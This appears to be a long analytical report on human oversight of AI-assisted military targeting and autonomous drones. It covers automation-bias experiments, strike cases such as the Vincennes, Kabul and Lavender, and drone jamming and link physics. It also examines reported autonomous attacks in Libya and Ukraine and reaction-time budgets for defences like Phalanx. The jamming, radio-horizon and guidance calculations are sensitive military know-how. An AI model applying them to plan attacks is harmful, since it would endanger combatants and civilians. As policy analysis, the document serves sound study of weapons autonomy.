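These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes, but they do not show that the soldiers decided well. A preference for human intelligence officers is useful only if those officers are right more often than the computer. An explanation that makes people more willing to approve a strike improves accuracy only if it increases approval more for correct targets than for false ones.

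In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian team (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured right and wrong decisions. They showed 81 trainee officers video of a person approaching friendly troops and asked the trainees to choose between shooting and holding fire. Some clips had correct labels like those recognition software produces, some had wrong labels and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions. The team then darkened and blurred the video so that trainees would need the labels more, and still found no effect, though only 27 people took part in that round.

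The object the person was holding mattered far more. In the clear clips, trainees facing someone in military clothing made the right decision about 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only about 32% of the time if the person held an oddly shaped camera. Wrong labels did not mislead the trainees, but they often misjudged the person with the camera even when the label was right. Human review of this kind would have left most of the software's errors uncorrected and added new ones.

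*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by contrast, found that random advice from a robot reduced people's accuracy by about 20%. In two simulations, participants identified enemies and civilian allies, then heard the robot's second opinion. They abandoned enemy identifications more readily than civilian ones, so bad advice dissuaded them from attacking more easily than it persuaded them to attack. They also deferred to the robot more often when their first answer was wrong, and they had been less sure of those answers.

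Confidence may explain part of the disagreement between these studies, because people tend to ignore the machine when they can see for themselves and rely on it when they are unsure. It probably also matters whether people make a judgement before they see the machine's advice, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, which had volunteers judge the guilt of defendants, rests on the expectation that people who judge first comply less with a wrong machine. A military reviewer usually cannot judge first, because the coloured box is on the screen from the start. None of these experiments reproduced a long shift of approvals under orders to produce targets.

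### Four attacks

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, reported a descending one with a military code. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The inquiry's findings suggest that the crew instead misread accurate data because they expected an attack.

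The Patriot air-defence system failed in nearly the opposite way in Iraq in 2003. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, after the software misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. In April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of machine and human failures, in which errors occurred in the automatic tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and crews then followed their established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss noted that crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system. It also found that the battery lacked a direct link to the wider air picture, and so had little information against which to check its own radar.

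On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, with a missile aimed at a white Toyota. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had attacked the city's airport, and intelligence reports had warned of another attack involving such a car. Drones followed the Toyota for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers that analysts took for explosives most likely held water. Nobody has shown that recognition software played a part. People with hours of video available classified the car, chose it as the target and ordered the strike. The US Air Force's inspector general found no breach of the law of war, but blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the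 strike.

The Kabul strike shows that human control does not guarantee accuracy. The analysts had far more time than a Patriot crew, but they used it to collect further signs of what they expected to see. They kept watching through the same cameras and interpreting the footage with the same suspicion.

Lavender, the Israeli scoring database, is the most disputed of the four cases. In a column that the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted in 2026, Kenneth Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, quotes an intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on each proposed target, handled dozens a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human". The sensor data were phone records and similar traces rather than pictures, so the officer had little in front of him that could have contradicted the score.

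The Israeli military rejects this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and said in 2024 that its databases only help analysts and that its rules require them to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the outcome to the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept.

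Even with that correction, there would still be a failure, but at a different point. Roth writes that about 10% of the people on the lists did not belong to Hamas's military wing and that the military conceded this, though the figure also appears in the anonymous officers' accounts. Press reports put the number of people flagged at about 37,000. If both numbers are roughly right, some 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and only an effective review could have kept them from becoming targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 in little more than 200 hours.

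The Israeli experiment and the reports from Gaza need not contradict each other. Participants in the experiment considered a few strikes, and nobody was waiting for their answers. Roth describes an army whose demand for targets after 7 October 2023 had overridden its earlier review procedures. Even a sceptical officer will approve strikes quickly if his orders leave him no time to do anything else. Kahn and colleagues themselves blame commanders who write procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

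### Fear, anger and judgment

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that machines could behave better in war than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is certain, even if it is destroyed as a result. It also feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it would not discard evidence that contradicts earlier assumptions, a failing he connects with the Vincennes. He compares robots with real soldiers, citing a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians. He argues that engineers could build such machines, and that they could be an improvement without being perfect, but he does not claim that they already exist.

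People who have fought confirm much of Arkin's premise. Reed, drawing on three wars, writes in *Keep the Human in the Loop* that both restraint and its collapse are human, and that after two days of combat a man deciding what to do with prisoners "does not weigh it cleanly." One of the Israeli officers whom Roth quotes trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. The officer added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." His remark supports Arkin on the danger of grief, but it also describes someone who felt no need to check the machine's output because it was unemotional.

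In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues for human judgment using a case in which his own failed. In August 2009, his unit was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

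Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is little to confuse them. He objects to their use in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context, behaviour and social cues to tell which. Ramos says software compares pixels with learned patterns, and that it "computes; it does not judge." He argues that some problems are not data problems, in reply to people such as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt who expect more data and computing power to close the gap.

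His own story fits that argument imperfectly. An experienced officer with good information and plenty of context still fired on his own side, because three reports seemed to confirm each other but did not come from three independent views of who was at that position. The episode best supports the use he himself allows, software that challenges a person's belief before he fires. A single battle could not establish his claim that AI *structurally* cannot judge a street scene.

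Arkin's case has a similar weakness, because removing fear and anger leaves other sources of error. The Australian trainees who shot at a man with a camera were safe in a laboratory, and software confuses a tractor with a tank even though it has no emotions. Whether a machine would hold its fire when uncertain depends on a threshold that people set, and an army under pressure can lower it. Arkin's argument is most persuasive where sensors can settle the question, as they could have over the Persian Gulf in 1988. Ramos's argument is stronger where the lawfulness of an attack depends on what a person intends, since no published test shows software judging intent reliably.

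A person can also decline to attack a lawful target, which is a matter of restraint rather than accuracy or calm. In 2022, Reed asked his platoon commander in Ukraine for permission to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post. The commander refused because the sector was quiet and the Russians would retaliate. Shereshevsky calls this restraint a foundation of the law of war, which permits attacks on enemy forces but never requires them. He fears that targeting software will erode this restraint. He suggests that a traditional staff might find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty in a day. Even if every target were correctly identified, the destruction would be far greater than before.

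### Conditions for a useful review

The calculations, experiments and cases point to four things that a reviewer needs.

A human reviewer most needs *independent information*, because a person who sees only the software's picture will repeat many of its mistakes. Adding a different type of sensor, having the reviewer record a judgment before the software's label appears, or showing the reviewer the candidates that the software rejected helps more than a second look at the same video. Explanations of the software's reasoning help less than these measures because they use the same data. Reviewers can also become less independent as they work with the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, which is a reason to have some reviewers who do not use the software every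 day.

Reviewers also need more time when there are more flags. At two minutes each, the 39 flags from the road take 78 minutes, and some of the vehicles will have gone by then. Staff cuts reduce the time available. Kahn and colleagues report that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with twenty people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. This saves staff, but each target gets a small fraction of the human attention it once received. More time does not guarantee a better decision, as Kabul showed, unless somebody uses it to look for evidence against the strike.

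*Authority to refuse* has to exist in practice as well as on paper. An officer who must justify rejections but not approvals, or whose superiors count targets per day, will learn to approve. After the Kabul strike, the inspector general recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias. One way to do this is to make a team member responsible for arguing that the target is a civilian, so that refusal is part of someone's job and doesn't depend on courage.

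Finally, reviewers need *feedback on errors*. Unless they learn which approvals were wrong, they cannot improve, and the army cannot measure the two rates on which the value of the review depends. Real bombs are too rare to give airport screeners this feedback, so their employers insert images of fake ones into luggage scans. A targeting staff could do the same with recorded false flags whose true identity it knows. These planted errors would keep reviewers alert and show how many they catch. Real strikes are harder to learn from because video of a burning truck seldom shows who was driving it, so someone has to investigate afterward.

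## From remote control to attack without an operator

A drone's remote operator can call off a bad attack only while the control link works, and in Ukraine links often fail shortly before impact. Both armies have responded by strengthening the link and by building drones that need it less. The second approach leads gradually from remote piloting to attacks that nobody supervises.

### What a control link carries

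A control link carries the operator's commands, video, and readings such as the vehicle's position, height and battery charge. Video takes far more data than the rest, and the operator needs it to judge a target.

A remote pilot who steers a drone by hand needs prompt video all the way to the target, but short messages may be enough if software does the flying. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that in October 2026 a US F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical instructions to an uncrewed jet in flight, and the jet's software carried them out. But a fighter pilot has many other sensors to judge by, while a soldier in a dugout may have only the drone's camera.

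One operator can also watch only a limited number of cameras. In January, Chinese state television showed what it said was a single soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, a claim nobody has independently verified. If that soldier looked at each drone's video for one second, checking them all would take more than three minutes.

### Delay, terrain and jamming

Signal delay makes a moving target hard to hit. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and US manufacturers. It describes delays of two to three seconds for pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft steered using a live camera feed. A truck at 50 km/h travels 28 to 42 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

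This matters more when the drone approaches the truck head-on. At 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to close the last 500 metres if it chases the truck from behind, but only 12 seconds head-on. With a delay of 2.5 seconds, the pilot can see the effect of about 14 successive corrections during the chase and fewer than 5 head-on.

Terrain can break the link altogether. The radio signals that most drones use travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block them. Over smooth ground, the greatest possible distance is roughly:

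distance in km = 4.1 × (√height of operator's antenna + √height of drone), with both heights in metres

An operator with a four-metre antenna could reach a drone at a height of 100 metres from about 49 km away. When the drone descends to four metres, the limit falls to about 16 km, and a hill or apartment block in between can cut the signal at a much shorter distance. A drone usually has to descend to strike, so the operator may lose the picture just as it becomes detailed enough to show who is there.

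Jamming drowns out a link's signal at the receiver by broadcasting strong radio energy on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable objects with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, and use larger equipment to disrupt wider areas. Being close helps the portable jammer because signal strength in open air falls with the square of distance. If the operator is 5 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres away, the jammer's signal is 400 times stronger at the drone.

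A drone at 100 km/h crosses the last 200 to 300 metres in 7 to 11 seconds. In that time, a truck could turn off the road or someone could walk into the blast area. A jammer near the target mainly affects the drone's receiver, so the operator may still receive video and see this happen after commands have stopped reaching the drone.

Armies also jam their own drones. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told CSIS that friendly jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones.

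### Cable, relays, last-stage guidance and flight without a link

The responses differ in who chooses the target and whether anyone can still stop the attack.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Effect of jamming near the target | Can a person stop the attack in the last seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio link | A person | Often cuts control | Only if the link survives |
| Cable | A person | None on the link | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
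| Relays | A person | Weaker than on a direct link | Only if every relay works |
| Last-stage guidance | A person | Little, once the software has locked on | Only if the link survives |
| No link, fixed target | A person, before launch | None on the link | No |
| No link, search by target profile | Software | None on the link | No |

A fibre-optic cable preserves human control of a drone best, because radio jammers cannot block the video and commands it carries. The drone unspools the cable behind it as it flies. Hindustan Times reports that Russia was the first to use such drones at scale. However, the drone can fly no farther than its cable allows, and the cable can snag or break.

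Relays pass the signal on from a better position, often from another drone flying high enough that the terrain doesn't block it. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, cites Ukrainian servicemen who say that Russian forces use Molniya drones as repeaters to attack supply routes as far as 20 to 25 km from the front. In 2025, Russia began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones pass on each other's signals. It relied on them more after SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026.

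Relays help more with terrain than with jamming. In the earlier example, a relay 1 km from the drone would reduce the jammer's advantage from 400 times to 16 times. That may still not be enough, and an enemy can shoot the relay down.

With last-stage guidance, the software locks on to the target the pilot has designated, following it from one video frame to the next and steering towards it. If the lock begins outside the jammer's range, jamming the pilot's link can no longer make the drone miss. According to CSIS, onboard software recognises targets in combat at an average range of 1 km, and at up to 2 km in ideal conditions.

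Locking on from farther away makes the target easier to hit but harder to check. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a six-metre vehicle spans about 38 pixels at 100 metres, 8 at 500 metres and 4 at 1 km. A lens with a narrower field of view would show more detail, and one widely used Ukrainian system enlarges part of the picture to help the pilot identify the target. A drone that locks on at 1 km flies for another 36 seconds at 100 km/h. If jamming cuts the link during that time, last-stage guidance can still steer the drone to the target, but the pilot cannot call off the attack.

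Software can take over nearly all the flying while a person still chooses the target. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor that shot down a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone. The operator chose the Shahed on a screen with one click, and the interceptor then flew out, recognised it and struck. According to the headline, software handled 95% of the process, but the weapon is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition.

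Hindustan Times identifies two advantages of flying a drone without any link: an enemy has no link to jam, and no transmission reveals where the operator is. Outlook India (2026) rightly cautions that resistance to jamming does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. For example, people can choose a bridge as the target and then send a drone to it without a link.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The most widely quoted evidence for last-stage guidance comes from people with an interest in its success. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). The ministry buys these systems and has to justify the cost to the public and to foreign backers.

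The tenfold increase was in the number of successes, not the hit rate. The ministry gave neither the starting number nor the number of attempts. If 100 guided drones scored 50 hits in January and 1,000 scored 500 in September, successes would rise tenfold while the hit rate stayed at 50%.

Growth in use is probably part of the explanation, judging by other Ukrainian figures. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that drone deliveries were almost 3.7 times as high as a year earlier. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) reports that the military's system for logging drone and artillery missions processed about 196,000 records a month at the start of the year and more than 1.8 million in September. That is also a ninefold rise, but the military began actively using the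 system only in March, so some of the increase probably reflects better record-keeping.

The ministry made its claim while announcing a test of seven manufacturers' guidance systems. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven systems passed, and the ministry recommended them for procurement.

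A shared test scenario with a clear pass mark provides better evidence than a manufacturer's video, but three attempts are too few to establish a hit rate. If a system hits with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it passes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). A system that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time passes about 90% of the time. Even if all seven systems hit only 60% of the time, six or more would pass in nearly a quarter of such tests. The ministry's account of the test mentions no decoys, jamming or civilian vehicles that the drone could have confused with the target.

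CSIS's interviewees said that small FPV drones usually succeed on 10 to 15% of missions and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, and cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These estimates are consistent, since an army needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12% success rate, and between one and two at 75%.

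However, the gain depends on how skilled the pilots in the comparison are. CSIS reports a three- to fourfold improvement, although its own percentages imply 3.5- to 8-fold. Against highly skilled pilots, the improvement is only 1.4- to 2.7-fold. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making up for inexperience, which is still valuable to an army that can teach the basics of these systems in a day or less.

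The estimates from CSIS, a research institute, rest largely on interviews with manufacturers who sell the systems and officials who want more of them. Breaking Defense (2025) notes that the study's author, Kateryna Bondar, once advised the Ukrainian government. That experience probably helped her get candid interviews, but it is also a reason to want independent figures.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a drone guidance module from $150, claims that the module raises hit rates two to five times. Hindustan Times reports that it adds 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone. At that price, doubling the hit rate would cut the cost per hit by at least 40%. A fivefold gain is possible only if the original hit rate is 20% or lower, because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

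The three claims agree on the direction of the effect, and the physics of jamming gives good reason to believe it. But a success in these figures means that the drone hit what the pilot had designated, whether or not that target was lawful. CSIS adds that soldiers expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point.

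If the number of attacks stays the same, a higher hit rate also means more hits on civilian vehicles that pilots designate by mistake. Suppose pilots designate a civilian vehicle in 5 of every 100 attacks. At a hit rate of 15%, 100 attacks produce 15 hits, of which 0.75 on average are on civilian vehicles. At 75%, they produce 75 hits, including an average of 3.75 on civilian vehicles. The share of wrongful hits stays at 5%, but their number rises fivefold. If the army instead launched a fifth as many drones, it would destroy as many military targets as before and hit no more civilian vehicles. Guidance could also spare some bystanders, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot over a village can crash into people there.

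### An attack that nobody can recall

The equipment for last-stage guidance is nearly sufficient for a fully automated attack. Hindustan Times notes that a drone with last-stage guidance and a fully automated one can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. CSIS describes an add-on module from the Ukrainian company ZIR System that recognises categories such as infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks. The company hopes to let users upload a mission to find and attack targets within a specified zone.

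In such an attack, people make their decisions before launch, when they choose an area, a route, a target profile and sometimes a time limit. The drone then navigates without a radio link, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images. When it reaches the area, its software searches for objects that match the profile.

If several objects match, the software chooses one by a rule its developers wrote, perhaps taking the nearest, the highest-scoring or the first. It then steers the drone into that object. If nothing matches, the drone may crash, return or attack a reserve target, depending on its instructions.

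People who launch a drone without a communications link cannot change its instructions during the flight. At 100 km/h, the drone takes more than eight minutes to fly 14 km, and in that time the target may leave or civilians may arrive. A pilot watching a video feed could turn away from an area that no longer contains a target, but a drone without a link keeps searching.

An area with no military targets is especially dangerous because any match there is false. With the 2% false-alarm rate from the earlier road example, a drone that passed 100 civilian vehicles and no military ones would have an 87% chance of finding at least one match. At the stricter threshold, with a 0.2% rate, the chance would be 18%. A smaller search area, a shorter time limit or a profile that few civilian objects fit would reduce the danger, but people have to set these before launch.

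Without a data link, the operator's station also has no video of the drone's approach, which it usually has when the drone is remotely piloted. To learn what happened in the attack, somebody has to send another drone or search the wreckage.

### Libya, 2020

Public claims about autonomous attacks are hard to assess because people use "robotic" and "autonomous" interchangeably. Scientific American quoted Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian commander, in 2024 as saying that his country "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". That December, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. CSIS concluded in 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield.

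In the best-known early claim, a United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and lethal autonomous weapons systems had attacked retreating convoys in Libya the year before. The convoys belonged to forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, which were withdrawing from Tripoli. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, as an example, and said that the weapons' programming allowed them to attack without a data connection to an operator.

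This shows at most that the weapons could attack on their own. The panel did not establish which area or target profile people had set, whether a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in any particular attack, or whether such an attack had killed anyone. An operator can also choose a Kargu-2's targets, so finding one at the scene does not show that it chose its own. The manufacturer has said that an operator must order each attack, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Scientific American still described the deaths as "rumours" in 2024, which remains fair.

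### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, claimed that a one-time test with ten quadcopters had taken place about two years earlier. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), people programmed the drones to fly several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then switch to a "Terminator mode". In that mode, the drones had no communications link and software chose what to attack.

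Tom's Hardware reports that people later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed "one truck". Kokhanovskyy said of the mode, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, the commander largely decided who would die by choosing the area. Such an attack could be lawful only if everyone in the area was a legitimate target throughout, and a drone that attacks everyone it detects cannot spare a soldier who is surrendering.

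Ten drones produced at most three identified hits. The other seven or more may have missed, failed, struck the same objects or hit something that the later flights did not find. A piloted drone that arrives afterwards can film a body and a burnt truck, but its footage cannot show which weapon hit them or what that weapon's software classified them as. The test therefore provides neither a hit rate nor a precision figure.

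The evidence comes from one man whose company makes drones, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He was in a position to know, and admitting to such a test could draw criticism as well as attract customers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualifies the account with "if confirmed" and places the test around mid-2024. SOFX says the test took place during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which seems inconsistent with that date because Russia was then attacking at Chasiv Yar. Ukraine could, however, have made a local counterattack. The account is plausible, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

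### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

Investigators had physical evidence in the third case. On 6 July 2026, a small fixed-wing drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others, none of which transmitted radio signals. Russian operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. The drone hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets (a student, 19), Oleksii Svirin (41) and Roman Karpii (48) died of their injuries.

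The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, drawing on accounts from Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. According to Hindustan Times, two of them contained a consumer minicomputer that sells from $249. Its data was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified what to attack. They concluded that the drone had most likely been heading for the station's propane tanks.

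News reports differ on how much the software chose. Hindustan Times says the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the operators directed it to a specific petrol station and the software selected a target there during the last part of its flight.

The drone was fully automated if it would have dived at any propane tank along its route. If it could attack only the tanks at that station, it would resemble a munition sent against a specific group of targets, which the Pentagon's directive calls semi-autonomous. The code that investigators recovered could help to settle which it was, but the published accounts do not give enough detail.

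The deaths appear to have resulted from a steering error rather than mistaken recognition. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the station. By then, the software had apparently identified the kind of object it was meant to find. A pilot with a working link might have seen the building in time, or noticed the people beside it and turned away. But piloted drones also hit buildings, and a pilot whose link failed during the descent could not have helped.

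Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Earlier, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026), Bondar judged that Russia had "likely" already fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and kept using it despite civilian casualties. "Casualties" can mean people who were only injured, so both statements can be true, but Zaporizhzhia was probably not the first time such a weapon harmed civilians.

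Her assessment of the V2U relied on several kinds of evidence. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted drones found no components that would let an operator control them, but they found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. Observers also saw the drones select targets and coordinate with each other using visual markings. The lack of radio parts is weak evidence by itself, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a link either.

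The Zaporizhzhia evidence is much stronger than the evidence from Libya or Bakhmut, but it comes from one side of the war, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed the autonomous targeting. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the minicomputer, but this is not evidence about the software. The reports also differ on where the hardware came from. Hindustan Times attributes it to two drones from the group that flew into the city, while The Insider refers to "other Russian drones".

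Investigators could read from the recovered computer which objects the developers had trained the software to attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that nobody can verify what such drones saw or targeted, even after a strike. But the instructions on the computer were set before launch, so they don't show what the software had selected when the drone hit the wall. Investigators would need a record from the flight to establish that, and no published account mentions one.

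## Speed and the time left for a human decision

Lack of time, like jamming, is a reason to take the operator out of an attack, because a missile may arrive before anyone has decided to shoot at it. The strength of this reason depends on how many seconds the threat leaves and how many a person needs to decide.

### The time budget

For a defence against an approaching weapon, the time budget is:

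time budget = distance at detection / closing speed − time the defence itself needs

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, approaching at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. If a person takes 10 seconds to decide whether to fire at each missile, they can decide on five missiles arriving together, but ten would take 100 seconds.

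Even five is optimistic, because the ship has to track a missile long enough to aim, and its own shot then takes time to reach it. The table uses an assumed total of 15 seconds for both steps.

| Assumed attack | Time to arrival | Time budget | Decisions at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected at 15 km, 300 m/s | 50 s | 35 s | 3 |
| Detected at 25 km, 300 m/s | 83 s | 68 s | 6 |
| Detected at 15 km, 900 m/s | 17 s | 2 s | 0 |

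Better sensing can replace a human decision, but it can also leave much more time for one by detecting a threat earlier. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar just as it cuts a drone pilot's radio link. By the same formula, an antenna 16 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at four metres from about 25 km. A powerful enough radar on an aircraft at 1,000 metres could detect it from about 138 km, which gives more than seven minutes' warning.

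A crew can also make one decision for a whole group. Judging that ten objects flying at the ship in formation are hostile takes little longer than judging one, though a mistake then applies to all ten.

When Houthi forces in Yemen fired missiles and drones at shipping in the Red Sea in 2023 and 2024, the crew of the US destroyer Carney sometimes had only seconds to respond. Its commander, Jeremy Robertson, said that an encounter with an anti-ship ballistic missile lasted "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds", as Stancy reports in *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, though he did not specify which events marked the start and finish. In that time his sailors had to decide whether and how to respond, and they relied on responses they had planned in advance. A trained crew can evidently decide in seconds if it has done most of the thinking beforehand. These sailors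 were also on board the ship; for a remote operator, a link delay of two or three seconds would use up between a fifth and a third of the shortest encounter.

### Automatic close-in defences

In early 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of another destroyer, USS Gravely, before the ship's close-in gun shot it down. US destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report republished by Style Magazine as *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At 300 metres a second, a missile covers eight miles in about 43 seconds and one mile in about five, which is too little time for a 10-second decision.

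Navies developed automatic guns "for automated responses that exceed human reaction times," according to *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a US Navy article. The US Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) says the Phalanx gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, then check whether the target has been destroyed.

The crew choose whether a person orders the gun to fire or it fires automatically. In automatic mode, it can attack incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, as Watts explains in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, adds that operators are always present to take control if needed. Both descriptions can be true, because someone can sit at the console without approving each burst. But a supervisor with five seconds to intervene has little chance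 of preventing the first mistaken burst and is more likely to stop the next one.

The more useful human decision comes earlier, when a captain switches the automatic mode on. A captain entering dangerous waters may have hours to consider the intelligence, the civilian air traffic and the positions of friendly aircraft. The automatic mode therefore lets people make the judgment while they still have time to do it properly, but they are judging a situation rather than a particular object.

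The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can attack on their own under human supervision. These countries use them to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. One example is the US military's C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), which includes a land-based version of Phalanx that shoots at shells and rockets before they hit a base.

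Even campaigners against autonomous weapons treat these defences differently from other automated weapons. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, acknowledges that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that, apart from landmines, automated targeting began mainly at sea and in the air, where surroundings are generally less complex.

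The surroundings at sea allow the gun to use a simple target profile. Hardly any civilian object flies straight at a warship at 300 metres a second, so speed and course provide most of the information needed to identify a threat. On a city street, speed and course do not distinguish a civilian truck from a military one. As with the assembly area in the earlier example, nearly everything that fits the profile around a ship under attack is a real target. The gun's short range also limits the area the captain has to consider, whereas a street can fill with new people within a minute.

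These advantages shrink as the list of targets grows. The current version of Phalanx can also attack helicopters, drones and small fast boats, and a fishing boat or rescue helicopter is much easier to mistake for one of those than for a missile. Civilian aircraft also fly over the sea, as the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 showed. On land, rounds that miss come down among people. The land-based Phalanx fires self-destructing rounds, according to Military Periscope, while the Navy lists armour-piercing rounds for the ship's gun.

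### Reaction time and the number of targets

Reacting quickly to one target and handling many targets in a day are separate abilities, and improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

Phalanx reacts quickly but cannot fire for long. Watts cites a report that it can track up to six targets at once, but it has only one gun. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds and the gun fires 4,500 a minute at missiles, so it can fire for about 21 seconds. If each target takes a two-second burst, the gun can attack ten before reloading, however fast its computer is.

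Planned air strikes show the opposite pattern. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, describes the US military's 72-hour air tasking cycle. Each cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets and produces orders for one day of flights. A new cycle starts every 24 hours, so planners work on about three at once. The force can therefore strike hundreds of targets a day, even though each target takes three days to go through the cycle.

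In a slow process, removing the person saves very little time. Suppose a strike on a fixed depot takes six hours to prepare, including five minutes for an officer to approve it. Removing the approval saves 5 of 360 minutes, or about 1.4%. In a 72-hour cycle, the same five minutes would be about 0.1%.

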